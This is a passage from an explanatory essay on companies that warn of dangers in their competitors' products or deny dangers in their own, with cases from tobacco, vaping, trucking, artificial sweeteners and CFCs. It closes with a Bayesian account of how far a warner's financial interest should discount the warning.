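The FTC's orders covered only existing brands, and the smaller companies had new ones ready. P. Lorillard, with about 6 per cent of the market, launched Kent in 1952 and promised "real health protection". Its television advertisements showed the dark stain that smoke left on the filter. Liggett & Myers called the filter on its L&M brand "just what the doctor ordered". Philip Morris treated its tobacco with a moistening agent that it said caused less irritation, and advertised a cigarette that "takes the FEAR out of smoking" (*Protects Your Health*, Stanford advertising archive, 2021).

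In such an advertisement, a company claims that smoking is dangerous but that its own brand is safe, or much less dangerous. The companies were right about the danger. But according to Stanford's SRITA archive, the industry's own chemists knew that most filters removed no more tar and nicotine than the same length of tobacco would have.

Kent's first filter removed a lot of tar, but it contained crocidolite, often considered the deadliest form of asbestos. Lorillard promoted it in medical journals as "so safe, so pure" that hospitals used the material to clean their air, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Filter Fraud*. *Asbestos-Associated Diseases in a Cohort of Cigarette-Filter Workers* (Talcott et al., 1989) followed 33 men who worked in 1953 at the factory that made the filter material. Twenty-eight of them had died by the time of the study, when about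 8 deaths would have been expected.

The advertising fits the theory well. The two largest companies, Reynolds and American Tobacco, sold 59 per cent of all cigarettes and never used fear advertising during the cancer scare, while all four smaller companies did. Sales per person, which had risen almost every year since 1931, fell 3 per cent in 1953 and another 6 per cent in 1954. The only company to gain sales in 1954 was Brown & Williamson, one of the smallest, which concentrated on filter brands.

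The advertisements' share of the fall is harder to determine. Newspapers and magazines were reporting the cancer research at the same time, and *Reader's Digest*, then one of the most widely read magazines in the country, had campaigned against smoking for years. Calfee's best answer is a comparison with 1964, when the Surgeon General's first report on smoking got enormous publicity but FTC rules kept cigarette advertisements from appealing to fear. Sales per person fell 3.5 per cent that year and then recovered. This is some evidence that the advertisements made the earlier fall worse, but it is only one comparison, and by 1964 the news about cancer was no longer a surprise.

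### The tar race and the agreement that ended it

In the autumn of 1954 the FTC circulated draft advertising guides for the whole industry, and it issued them formally in 1955. Companies could no longer mention throats, lungs, doctors or any physical effect of smoking, and could state tar and nicotine levels only with competent scientific proof. They could still advertise taste and pleasure. Within months the stained filters disappeared from the advertisements, and sales recovered strongly.

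The filters got worse. A Kent cigarette yielded six times as much tar in 1955 as in 1952, and in 1957 Lorillard replaced its special filter with an ordinary one. Smokers could not tell, and filter brands grew from 10 per cent of sales in 1954 to 35 per cent in 1957, although magazine tests that year found that they generally delivered as much tar and nicotine as unfiltered cigarettes.

Those tests started a new contest, known as the Tar Derby. Companies could now cite published measurements as scientific proof. The smaller ones advertised low figures aggressively, and all of them improved their filters. Average tar and nicotine, weighted by sales, fell by more than a third between 1957 and 1960. In December 1959, FTC staff began closed negotiations with the six companies and told them the agency would now treat any tar figure as an implied health claim, which a company would have to support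 with studies of disease in smokers. Nobody had such studies. Early in 1960 the companies "voluntarily" agreed to stop advertising tar figures, and Lorillard went from advertising Kent's low tar to promising "a real good smoke". *Reader's Digest* tests in 1963 found popular brands much the same as in 1961.

Calfee concluded that competition had been informing smokers and improving cigarettes until the government stopped it. Cigarette companies could use this against the advertising ban that doctors were then proposing, although his account of how the companies had frightened one another made them look bad. His evidence that regulation weakened the competition is strong. But cigarette sales grew through the late 1950s, while companies were advertising tar levels and scientists were publishing more alarming research. A smoker who read that a brand had 22 per cent less tar may have felt safer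 and kept smoking.

### Did less tar save lives?

Calfee also wrote that lower tar had led to roughly proportionate falls in lung-cancer deaths. The standard reply is the US National Cancer Institute's Monograph 13, *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine* (2001), which found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

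The explanation is that smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so they compensate for a cigarette that delivers less by taking bigger or more frequent puffs, or by smoking more cigarettes. The official tar figures came from a machine that took one two-second, 35-millilitre puff every minute, however weak the smoke was. Manufacturers later added tiny holes to the filter, which let in air and lowered the machine's reading, but smokers often covered the holes with their lips or fingers.

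Compensation also explains why earlier studies had looked encouraging. Many compared people who smoked the same number of low-tar and high-tar cigarettes a day. If a smoker went from twenty cigarettes to thirty after switching to a low-tar brand, such a study would compare him with high-tar smokers who also smoked thirty, so it would miss the extra ten.

The early reduction in tar may still have helped a little. *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer* (Harris et al., 2004) found that men who smoked unfiltered high-tar brands were 44 per cent more likely to die of lung cancer than men who smoked medium-tar filter brands. Among filter brands, the risk did not clearly differ between medium, low and very low tar. Calfee may therefore have been partly right about the switch from unfiltered cigarettes, although people who chose filters may have differed in other ways too.

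The FTC's 1959 demand for evidence about disease seems more justified in hindsight, because the later evidence did not support most of what the companies had implied. But the agency reversed its policy in 1966, encouraged tar figures and ran the testing machine itself. It withdrew its approval of the figures only in 2008.

### The companies deny it together

In December 1953, with sales falling, the heads of the leading cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public-relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to the firm's notes, the executives readily admitted that their own advertising had helped create the health problem, but said that agreeing to stop it might break antitrust law. The notes also quote a company research director who dreamed of being first with a cancer-free cigarette: "What we could do to competition!" The FTC's guides solved the executives'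 problem the following year, because the government could lawfully impose limits that the companies could not safely agree on themselves, though this does not prove that the executives asked for the guides.

On 4 January 1954 the industry published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It said that experts disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes. The companies promised to pay for research and called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". Lorillard and Philip Morris both signed, though only a few months earlier they had been advertising their cigarettes by telling smokers that other brands might hurt them.

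In early 1954 this position was not absurd. The American Cancer Society was saying only that the evidence justified a suspicion, and some statisticians thought a third factor, such as heredity, might explain the link. But Claude Teague, a chemist at Reynolds, had reviewed the research for the company in February 1953 and found that the clinical studies tended to confirm the connection. The campaign was manufactured doubt and not just caution, because the industry held to its position for more than forty years while the evidence accumulated.

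The promised research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, spent about $300 million. Much of the research was sound and done by respectable scientists, but it was often about genetics or the basic biology of cancer and had little to do with cigarettes. Even sound studies let the companies say that scientists were still looking for the cause. Industry lawyers also picked some projects for their value in court. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product," a line now often used to sum up the episode.

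Tobacco companies' private papers also contradicted their public statements on addiction. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote in a memo that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 Congressman Ron Wyden asked the heads of seven tobacco companies whether nicotine was addictive. James Johnston of Reynolds answered that cigarettes did not meet "the classic definition of addiction", as Wyden, now a senator, recalls in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Philip Morris did not publicly acknowledge the scientific evidence that smoking causes disease until 1999.

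### Calling it junk

By the 1990s the companies were also defending themselves against the charge that smoking harmed non-smokers. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. The next month Ellen Merlo, a Philip Morris executive, wrote that the "overriding objective" was to discredit the EPA's report.

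That year APCO, a public-relations firm working for Philip Morris, set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, chaired by a former governor of New Mexico. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"*, used internal company documents to show that Philip Morris had created the group and paid for it. The coalition presented itself as a movement of scientists and citizens concerned about bad science in general, and it took up other subjects so that second-hand smoke would be one example among many. Steven Milloy, who later ran the coalition, also ran JunkScience.com, a website that attacked research on second-hand smoke along with other environmental and health warnings.

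This was the third-party technique again, but this time the third party said there was nothing to fear. People who heard that the EPA's report was a scare had reason to think that the critic was independent and the agency was not. In fact the EPA had no commercial interest in the matter, and the cigarette company had paid for the accusation.

The critics had a point about the report. A federal judge ruled in 1998 that the agency had chosen its studies selectively and relaxed its usual statistical standard from 95 per cent confidence to 90. An appeals court threw out his decision in 2002, ruling that the courts had no power to review that kind of report, so it did not decide whether he was right about the statistics. Later evidence settled the larger question of whether second-hand smoke is harmful. Reviewers with tobacco ties had usually found it harmless, but in 2006 the Surgeon General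 concluded that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 per cent. In the same year a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking, second-hand smoke and low-tar cigarettes.

### Philip Morris asks for regulation

While the government's racketeering case was still in progress, Philip Morris was lobbying for stricter control of its own industry. It sold about half of America's cigarettes and had supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration since around 2001. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next two largest companies, opposed the bill Philip Morris backed, arguing that it would lock in the company's market lead. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, found from company documents that Philip Morris expected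 regulation to repair its reputation and help it in lawsuits.

Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act in 2009 with the support of both Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group. In Yandle's terms, the health group was the Baptist and Philip Morris the bootlegger. The law restricted advertising, which a new brand needs more than Marlboro does. It also required the FDA's permission for any product that had not been on the American market by 15 February 2007. To get permission, a manufacturer has to show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", counting both the smokers who might quit and the non-smokers who might start (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026).

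Ordinary cigarettes already on sale could stay. No electronic cigarette had been on the American market by the 2007 date, so when the FDA extended the law to them in 2016, all of them needed permission. As a result, the most dangerous product faced the easiest rules. Philip Morris probably didn't plan this, because it had backed the bill years before e-cigarettes mattered commercially. Even so, the effect on newcomers is large. The FDA has received more than 27 million applications over the past five years and authorised 45 e-cigarettes, according to Bloomberg Government's *E-Cigarette Makers Object to How FDA Will Review Flavored Vapes* (2026).

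Tobacco companies were also unusually frank about the dangers of e-cigarettes. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported that the warning on MarkTen, an e-cigarette made by Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, described nicotine as "very toxic", which no American cigarette packet did. The companies may have wanted protection from lawsuits or a reputation for candour. They would also have benefited if smokers decided that vaping was no safer than smoking, but we cannot tell from the labels alone which motive mattered.

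### Reynolds and the disposable vape

Reynolds, which belongs to British American Tobacco, sells an authorised e-cigarette called Vuse. From about 2022 it lost customers to cheap disposable vapes sold without FDA authorisation, many of them from China. Some had very high nicotine levels and flavours such as "rainbow bubblegum". British American Tobacco estimated that single-use vapes accounted for about 70 per cent of American vape sales by 2024. The large tobacco companies responded with lawsuits, lobbying, marketing campaigns and intelligence operations, and in 2023 Reynolds complained to the FDA that the products were illegal and damaging legitimate businesses.

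Reynolds was right that the law required authorisation and that the products did not have it. But Reuters' *Battling unregulated vapes, Big Tobacco tries a new strategy* reported that in August 2025 the company announced its own disposable, Vuse One, which also lacked authorisation. The product's previous owner had applied in 2022, and the FDA had missed its legal deadline of 180 days for an answer. Reynolds argued that the agency was tolerating products with pending applications, and promised stricter marketing than its illegal competitors used. The FDA replied that a pending application gave no "legal safe harbor", and by October it had written to the company repeating that selling Vuse One was illegal.

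Reynolds's change of course suggests that lost sales had troubled the company more than missing paperwork. A spokesman more or less said so when he told Reuters that being shut out of the disposable market "weighs on our company's bottom line". The change does not make the company's earlier complaint false.

The government changed its position on 8 May 2026, when the FDA announced that it would generally not prioritise action against unauthorised vapes and nicotine pouches whose applications had passed its initial checks. Those checks establish only that an application is complete enough to review, not that the product is safe. For flavoured vapes, applicants must also have supplied the data for a health assessment. The FDA promised to publish a list of the products it would leave alone, and said the policy would let it concentrate its limited resources on companies that had not applied properly.

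On 30 April, Reynolds gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. Two days later its general counsel had lunch with Trump in Florida and, with two lobbyists, complained about the rules on flavoured vapes. Trump telephoned three senior health officials from the table, according to press reports cited in Wyden's letter. Wyden calls this a bribe. The dates fit his accusation but do not prove it, since the industry had been pressing for looser rules for years and Trump had already promised to "save vaping". The Senate Finance Committee letter asked Reynolds to provide its records on the donation by the end of August.

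The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued the FDA on 14 July in the federal court in Maryland that had struck down a similar FDA policy in 2019. They argue that the agency abandoned a duty Congress gave it and skipped the required public consultation, according to Reuters' *US FDA sued for allowing unauthorized vaping products* (2026). Dickos (2026), in *A New FDA Tobacco Enforcement Guidance Lawsuit*, expects the outcome to depend on whether the judge sees the new policy as abandoning that duty or as an ordinary choice about whom to pursue first. Even if the FDA loses, it could still decline to act against particular products.

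In the autumn, the maker of a flavoured vaping liquid asked to join the case to defend the policy, as Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reported, and two societies of lung doctors filed a brief opposing the policy. The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

Subsidiaries of Reynolds and Altria have gone to court against the FDA's rule on advance authorisation. They complain that slow reviews hold back their products while illegal Chinese ones flood the market (Law360, *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*). Altria still owns Philip Morris USA, which lobbied for the law behind that rule. In October, critics accused a Reynolds subsidiary of appealing to children by promoting fruit-flavoured vaping pods with scented mailers (Lim, 2026, *Vape critics accuse RJ Reynolds of marketing to kids*).

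### How dangerous is vaping?

Vaping is very probably much less harmful than smoking, but nobody knows by how much over a lifetime. Most of the damage from cigarettes comes from burning tobacco, and an e-cigarette heats a liquid without burning anything. The US National Academies report *Public Health Consequences of E-Cigarettes* (2018) found conclusive evidence that smokers who switch completely take in less of many toxic substances and carcinogens. It also found substantial evidence that young people who vape are more likely to try cigarettes, though that may be partly because the same teenagers are drawn to both.

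The best-known figure, that vaping is about 95 per cent less harmful than smoking, comes from an English public-health agency's 2015 report. It is based largely on the judgement of twelve experts, who scored the products themselves and admitted they had little hard evidence. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, criticised the figure for its lack of evidence and because some of the experts had links to industry. Lung cancer takes decades to develop and few people vaped before 2010, so the long-term studies that could replace the estimate do not exist yet.

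There is better evidence that e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Butler and colleagues, 2024) combined randomised trials and found that roughly 10 in 100 people quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, compared with 6 in 100 with products such as patches or gum.

In 2019 and early 2020, a lung injury killed 68 American vapers and put about 2,800 in hospital. Investigators traced most cases to vitamin E acetate, an additive in black-market cannabis cartridges, not to ordinary nicotine vapes. The outbreak is still a reason to care about what unreviewed products contain.

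Whether vaping does more good than harm depends on who takes it up. If vaping carried 5 per cent of the harm of smoking, one smoker who switched completely would avoid as much harm as 19 new vapers would suffer. If it carried 30 per cent, the harm to just over two new vapers would cancel out the benefit. Neither calculation includes young people who go on from vaping to cigarettes.

That is why flavours matter so much in the dispute. About 5 per cent of American middle and high school students vape, and 59 per cent of those had used a fruit flavour, according to survey figures in the Senate Finance Committee letter. Some former smokers say that adults trying to quit overwhelmingly prefer fruit flavours. But Wyden also cites an FDA memo from June 2026, which concluded that the industry's data had not shown fruit-flavoured vapes to be better than tobacco-flavoured ones at getting adults to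 switch from cigarettes.

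## What do the fights over trucks, artificial sweeteners and refrigerant gases add?

In each of these fights, companies wanted a government to restrict a product, but the outcomes differed. Railroads in the eastern United States secretly paid for a campaign against heavy trucks and won a veto in Pennsylvania, but had lost the same argument there by 1961. Sugar producers paid for research into the harms of cyclamate, a cheap artificial sweetener, and the United States banned it in 1969 on evidence that scientists now consider flawed. The chemical company DuPont spent more than a decade disputing that its refrigerant gases endangered the ozone layer, then supported limits that addressed a real danger and also suited the company.

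### Railroads against trucks

After the Second World War, the eastern railroads saw their competition with trucks for heavy long-distance freight as a fight for survival. They hired a publicity firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to press for lower weight limits, higher taxes on heavy trucks and stricter enforcement of traffic law. Byoir used the third-party technique, passing off its own material as the views of independent people and civic groups. Every publicity firm the railroads interviewed had offered to do this.

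In 1951 Pennsylvania's legislature took up the Fair Truck Bill, which would have let trucks carry heavier loads, but the governor vetoed it. Forty-one truck operators and their trade association then sued 24 railroads, the railroad presidents' association and Byoir under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) gives the fullest short account of the evidence.

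The trial judge found the railroads' campaign malicious and fraudulent, though he did not find that any particular statement in it was false. He wrote that the railroads took "a dramatic fragment of truth" and repeated it until it misled people. The truckers had also used fronts, asking people in other industries to lobby legislators without disclosing that the truckers were behind the request. The judge excused this because he thought the truckers were mostly defending themselves.

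The campaign against trucks contained a fair amount of truth, because heavy trucks do break up roads. Between 1958 and 1960, after the campaign had begun, American highway engineers drove loaded trucks round test tracks in Illinois and found that damage rises with roughly the fourth power of the weight on each axle. An axle carrying 20 per cent more weight therefore does about twice the damage (1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07). The heavier truck makes fewer trips, but not few enough to offset the extra damage. If the empty vehicle accounts for 40 per cent of the loaded weight, a fifth more total weight means a third more freight, so moving each ton of freight does about 55 per cent more damage.

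However, the same rule also supports the truckers' case, because the damage depends on the weight on each axle, and a truck with more axles can carry more freight without breaking up the road any faster. A limit on axle weight would have protected the pavement without shielding the railroads from competition, as a limit on the total load would.

The railroads had also complained that truckers did not pay their fair share of road costs. A 1997 federal study found that the heaviest trucks still paid less in road taxes than the costs they imposed, though that does not show what a fair share was in 1951.

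Little of this would have frightened customers. The railroads' lawyers pointed out that a campaign about trucks' unfair advantages implied that trucks were cheap, which gave shippers little reason to stop using them. The trial court found that some shippers had stopped anyway. Still, most of the railroads' gain had to come from laws that made each truck carry less and pay more.

### Why antitrust law let the railroads off

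The trial judge ordered the railroads to stop virtually all publicity against the truckers, whether or not they hid their part in it, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in February 1961.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion said that the Sherman Act forbids private companies from restraining trade, for example by agreeing on prices. When a valid law restrains trade, the government has done it, so the Act does not apply. Companies that join together to ask for such a law therefore do not break the Act either. Black added that a representative government has to be able to hear what people want from it. The Court also chose this reading because any other would have raised doubts about the constitutional right to petition.

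The railroads' motive made no difference. Black accepted, for the sake of argument, that they wanted only to destroy the truckers. But he observed that people seeking an advantage over competitors probably supply much of the information governments act on, and that silencing them would deprive officials of it.

The deception made no difference under the Sherman Act either. Black agreed that the third-party technique "falls far short of the ethical standards generally approved in this country", but he held that the Act was written for business conduct and was poorly suited to policing politics.

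Black's point about information is a good reason to let interested companies speak, but a weaker reason to let them hide their involvement, because a governor who does not know that a railroad wrote a civic group's letter cannot discount it. The truckers had asked for an order against undisclosed publicity, which would have dealt with that problem while leaving the railroads free to argue in their own name. The Court did not consider whether some other law could require disclosure.

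Under the opinion's one exception, a publicity campaign can still violate the Act if it is "a mere sham", with no real aim of influencing the government, and its purpose is to interfere directly with a competitor's business. The exception did not apply because the railroads were plainly trying to influence the government.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the exception in 1972, in a dispute between two groups of trucking companies. One group had allegedly worked together to oppose the other's applications for operating rights before state and federal agencies, and to prolong the cases through rehearings and appeals. According to Middle Tennessee State University's summary of the ruling, Justice William O. Douglas held that the right of petition did not necessarily protect companies acting together to deny others "free and unlimited access" to courts and agencies. In 1993 the Court narrowed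 the exception for lawsuits. A suit counts as a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect it to succeed and its real aim is to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself.

Lawyers call the general principle the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, after this case and a 1965 one involving the United Mine Workers. Under it, a company in the United States can usually campaign for a rule that hurts its competitors without breaking antitrust law, even if the danger it warns about isn't real.

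The victory did the railroads little good on the original issue, because Pennsylvania had enacted a law raising truck-weight limits by the time the Court ruled.

### Sugar and cyclamate

Carl Byoir & Associates later worked for American sugar producers. In 1976 it and the Sugar Association won a public-relations award for a campaign defending sugar against claims that it caused disease. *In defense of sugar* (Kearns, Glantz and Apollonio, 2019) analyses that campaign using the association's own papers. A few years earlier, the industry had attacked the artificial sweetener cyclamate.

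Cyclamate is about 30 times as sweet as sugar and cost about a tenth as much for the same sweetness. The FDA listed it as "generally recognized as safe" in the 1950s, despite an early scientific warning, quoted in the book chapter *Advising or Legitimizing*, that too little was known about long-term use to allow "uncontrolled distribution" in food. From 1963 to 1968, diet drinks' share of the American soft-drink market rose from 4 to 15 per cent.

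John Hickson, the research director of the sugar industry's foundation, told the *New York Times* in 1969 that if someone can undersell you by nine cents in ten, "you'd better find some brickbat you can throw at him". *Big Sugar's Sweet Little Lies* (Taubes and Couzens, 2012) reports that the industry had by then spent more than $600,000 on studies of every conceivable harm from cyclamate. EBSCO's *Artificial Sweetener Cyclamate Is Introduced* reports that the foundation alone spent $500,000 over two years, which may be part of that total. Either amount was small beside the $1 billion that a foundation spokesman said the industry stood to lose. Abbott Laboratories, the main American manufacturer of cyclamate, was making $14 million a year from it.

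The study behind the ban came from a commercial laboratory hired by Abbott, not from this programme. Researchers there fed rats a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin, another sweetener. Eight of the 80 rats on the highest dose, about 2.5 grams of the mixture per kilogram of body weight a day, developed bladder tumours. To match that dose, a 70-kilogram person would need to consume some 160 grams of cyclamate a day, which is as sweet as nearly five kilograms of sugar. Some of the rats had also received cyclohexylamine, a substance that gut bacteria can make from cyclamate, so the experiment could not show which of the three chemicals was responsible.

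The FDA took cyclamate off its safe list in October 1969 and banned it completely the next year. Under a 1958 law, evidence that a substance caused cancer in animals was grounds for removing it from the list.

Such a law makes it worthwhile for a competitor to pay for many studies. Suppose each study of a harmless substance has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding harm. Twenty independent studies then have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one such false result, even if every scientist is honest. The sugar industry's spending could have produced a ban this way, but the decisive result came from the manufacturer's own study.

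Some evidence suggests that the sugar industry did more than pay for research. In 1969 Abbott accused sugar producers of improperly influencing the FDA. A confidential tobacco-industry memo, quoted by Taubes and Couzens, described Hickson as a "supreme scientific politician" who had succeeded in getting cyclamate condemned on "somewhat shaky evidence". But Abbott had a product to defend, and the memo describes Hickson's reputation after he had moved to a research body for cigar makers. Neither establishes what he did at the FDA. The sugar money probably helped keep suspicion of cyclamate alive, but the rat result and the 1958 law would probably have been enough to get it banned anyway.

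Later research has mostly cleared cyclamate of causing cancer. *Lack of Genotoxic and Carcinogenic Potential for Nonsugar Sweeteners*, a 2025 review, reports that scientists now regard the rat study as flawed. The FDA upheld its ban in 1980. *From Sweetness to Mouthfeel*, also from 2025, reports that the European Union and Britain allow cyclamate, while the United States, Japan, Mexico and South Korea do not. The two reviews give different counts of the countries that permit it, more than 50 in one and more than 100 in the other.

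The countries that allow cyclamate also limit it, because gut bacteria turn it into cyclohexylamine, which is toxic in large enough amounts, and some people's bacteria make much more of it than others'. The international expert committee on food additives accepts up to 11 milligrams of cyclamate per kilogram of body weight a day, and the European committee accepts 7. For a person weighing 70 kilograms, those limits are 770 and 490 milligrams a day.

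While the sugar industry was looking for harm in cyclamate, it was also paying for a study of sugar. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*, found internal reports on Project 259, in which W. F. R. Pover, a biochemist at the University of Birmingham, compared rats on different diets. By September 1969 the foundation knew that the urine of sugar-fed rats contained less of a substance that inhibits an enzyme. Earlier research had linked high levels of that enzyme to bladder cancer. In 1970 Pover had nearly finished the main experiment, on blood fats, but needed another 12 weeks of funding. Hickson rated the project's value as "nil", and the foundation let the money run out. Nobody has found any published results.

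An unusual enzyme level in rats is far from proof that sugar causes cancer, and the foundation may have had other reasons to stop. Most of the documentary evidence also comes from one researcher, Cristin Kearns, who co-wrote the 2012 article under the name Couzens. Even so, the comparison is uncomfortable for the industry, which paid for studies of many possible harms from its competitor's product but did not fund 12 more weeks of research on its own.

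### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam. DuPont sold them as Freon and had about a quarter of the world's production capacity. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

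DuPont called the theory too weak to justify regulation and warned that the industries depending on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy. Unusually, it also promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health.

| | What scientists reported | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | A theory that CFCs destroy ozone | Opposed regulation and promised to stop if the evidence became credible |
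| 1979–83 | The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 | Ended its research on substitutes and helped lead opposition to new controls |
| 1985–86 | British scientists found a "hole" in the ozone over Antarctica, but its cause was still in dispute | Supported limits on worldwide emissions |
| Early March 1988 | | Rejected a request from senators that it stop production |
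| Later in March 1988 | An international panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere | Announced that it would end production |

DuPont's early doubts differed from the tobacco industry's. In 1974 no direct measurements supported the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, and for a few years new findings favored DuPont's position. The company and other manufacturers paid $3 million to $5 million for academic research on the theory. They also had an interest in waiting for the answer, since they could keep selling CFCs in the meantime.

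The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Six months later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the reason was a new report, which found that CFCs had probably caused a 2.3 per cent thinning of the ozone layer since 1969.

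### Money or science?

DuPont's patents on CFCs expired in the 1940s (Smith, 1998), so the popular explanation that it backed a ban because they were about to run out is wrong.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a better commercial explanation. The American ban on most CFC aerosols in 1978 left the industry with too many factories, and the price of CFCs barely rose for a decade. Substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Customers would pay this only if the government took CFCs off the market. Refrigerator makers would not object much, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

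DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 per cent of future demand for CFCs with one family of substitutes, the HCFCs. At five times the price, 40 per cent of the volume would bring in twice the revenue. Profits would have risen by less, because HCFCs cost more to make.

A treaty also suited DuPont better than an American law because it would apply to foreign competitors too. European companies had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the United States stopped, and American manufacturers had lost about a fifth of the world market.

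Some people go further and claim that DuPont pushed for the treaty to sell a substitute it already had. The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., quoted in the blog post *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), notes that DuPont patented a process for making one of the main substitutes in 1980, and that the head of its Freon division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market". Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, replies in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that knowing how to make a chemical is very different from having one that works in an air conditioner. DuPont stopped its research around 1980. When the US Environmental Protection Agency asked about alternatives in 1986, the company repeated what it had reported in 1979.

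Parson traces the story of a secret breakthrough to a 1993 paper that Maxwell co-wrote, based on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. In their 1997 article, Maxwell and Briscoe mention the breakthrough only as something the European companies feared.

The patent record supports Parson. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (2021; peer-reviewed version 2025), Dugoua compared 14 substitute chemicals with similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents mentioning the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by 135 per cent with a more cautious method. The rise was gradual and became statistically clear only in 1989, whereas companies with finished inventions would have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed. Smith found something similar in DuPont's budget, where research spending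 on substitutes reached the company's normal share of sales only in 1988.

So DuPont expected to profit from substitutes it had not yet developed. It could afford to change its mind because of that expectation and because CFCs were only about 2 per cent of its sales. But the expected profit does not explain the timing very well. In 1980 margins were already thin and the candidate chemicals were already known, yet DuPont abandoned them and kept opposing regulation for six more years. The main changes in 1985 and 1986 were the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and the renewed threat of American regulation.

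In its September 1986 statement, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions. It supported limits because its scientists could no longer say what rate of growth was safe, and it estimated that substitutes could be sold in volume in about five years if companies had the incentive to develop them. A purely scientific explanation must also account for March 1988, when the company dismissed deep cuts as "unwarranted, counterproductive and irresponsible" and then adopted a complete phase-out about three weeks later. New evidence had arrived in between, so the reversal was consistent with its 1975 promise. A DuPont manager later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think nobody needed to, because the company had settled the commercial question in 1986.

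DuPont's scientific and commercial motives are hard to separate even in principle, because the company knew that regulators were reading the same reports. A company that cared only about profit would also have changed its position when the evidence made regulation inevitable.

DuPont's later behaviour fits a mixture of the two. In 1991 it used new measurements to urge the American government to speed up the phase-out of CFCs. But it resisted limits on HCFCs, which also damage ozone, though much less. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and taxed the windfall manufacturers would otherwise have made as CFCs grew scarce.

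The treaty has stopped 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), and in 2022 a United Nations scientific panel projected that the ozone over Antarctica would recover by about 2066. DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies had bought its most profitable remaining CFC to clean circuit boards. Instead of waiting for an expensive substitute, they switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned the process so that the boards did not need cleaning.

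## How much should a warner's financial interest lower our belief?

A warner's financial interest should usually remove most of the weight we give the warning, leaving our belief in the danger about where it was before. It should not lower our belief further, because a speaker's motive doesn't affect whether a wire, a reactor or a pesticide is dangerous. The same discount applies when a company denies that its own product does harm. The size of the discount should depend on the field, since researchers have found a very large gap between the findings of industry-linked and independent reviews of second-hand smoke, but a much smaller one in drug trials.

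### The genetic fallacy

People commit the *genetic fallacy* when they reject a claim because of its source, without looking at the evidence for it. The coal lobby, which wanted to sell coal, called nuclear reactors uninsurable. It would have been a fallacy to conclude from this motive that reactors were insurable, and insurers did refuse to cover the full cost of an accident.

A warner's financial interest matters little when people can check the claim themselves. The Long Island oil dealers told householders that their insurance policies excluded nuclear accidents, which any householder could check by reading the policy. The dealers also wrote that a reactor accident could be worse than anything in history, and few householders had the training to judge that. People who cannot check a claim have to rely on the speaker's word, so it matters a great deal whether the speaker would have said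 the same thing if the danger had been imaginary.

### Working out what a warning is worth

Bayes's rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives the weight of a person's word:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how probable the danger seemed before the warning, and the posterior odds express how probable it should seem afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance that this speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not real.

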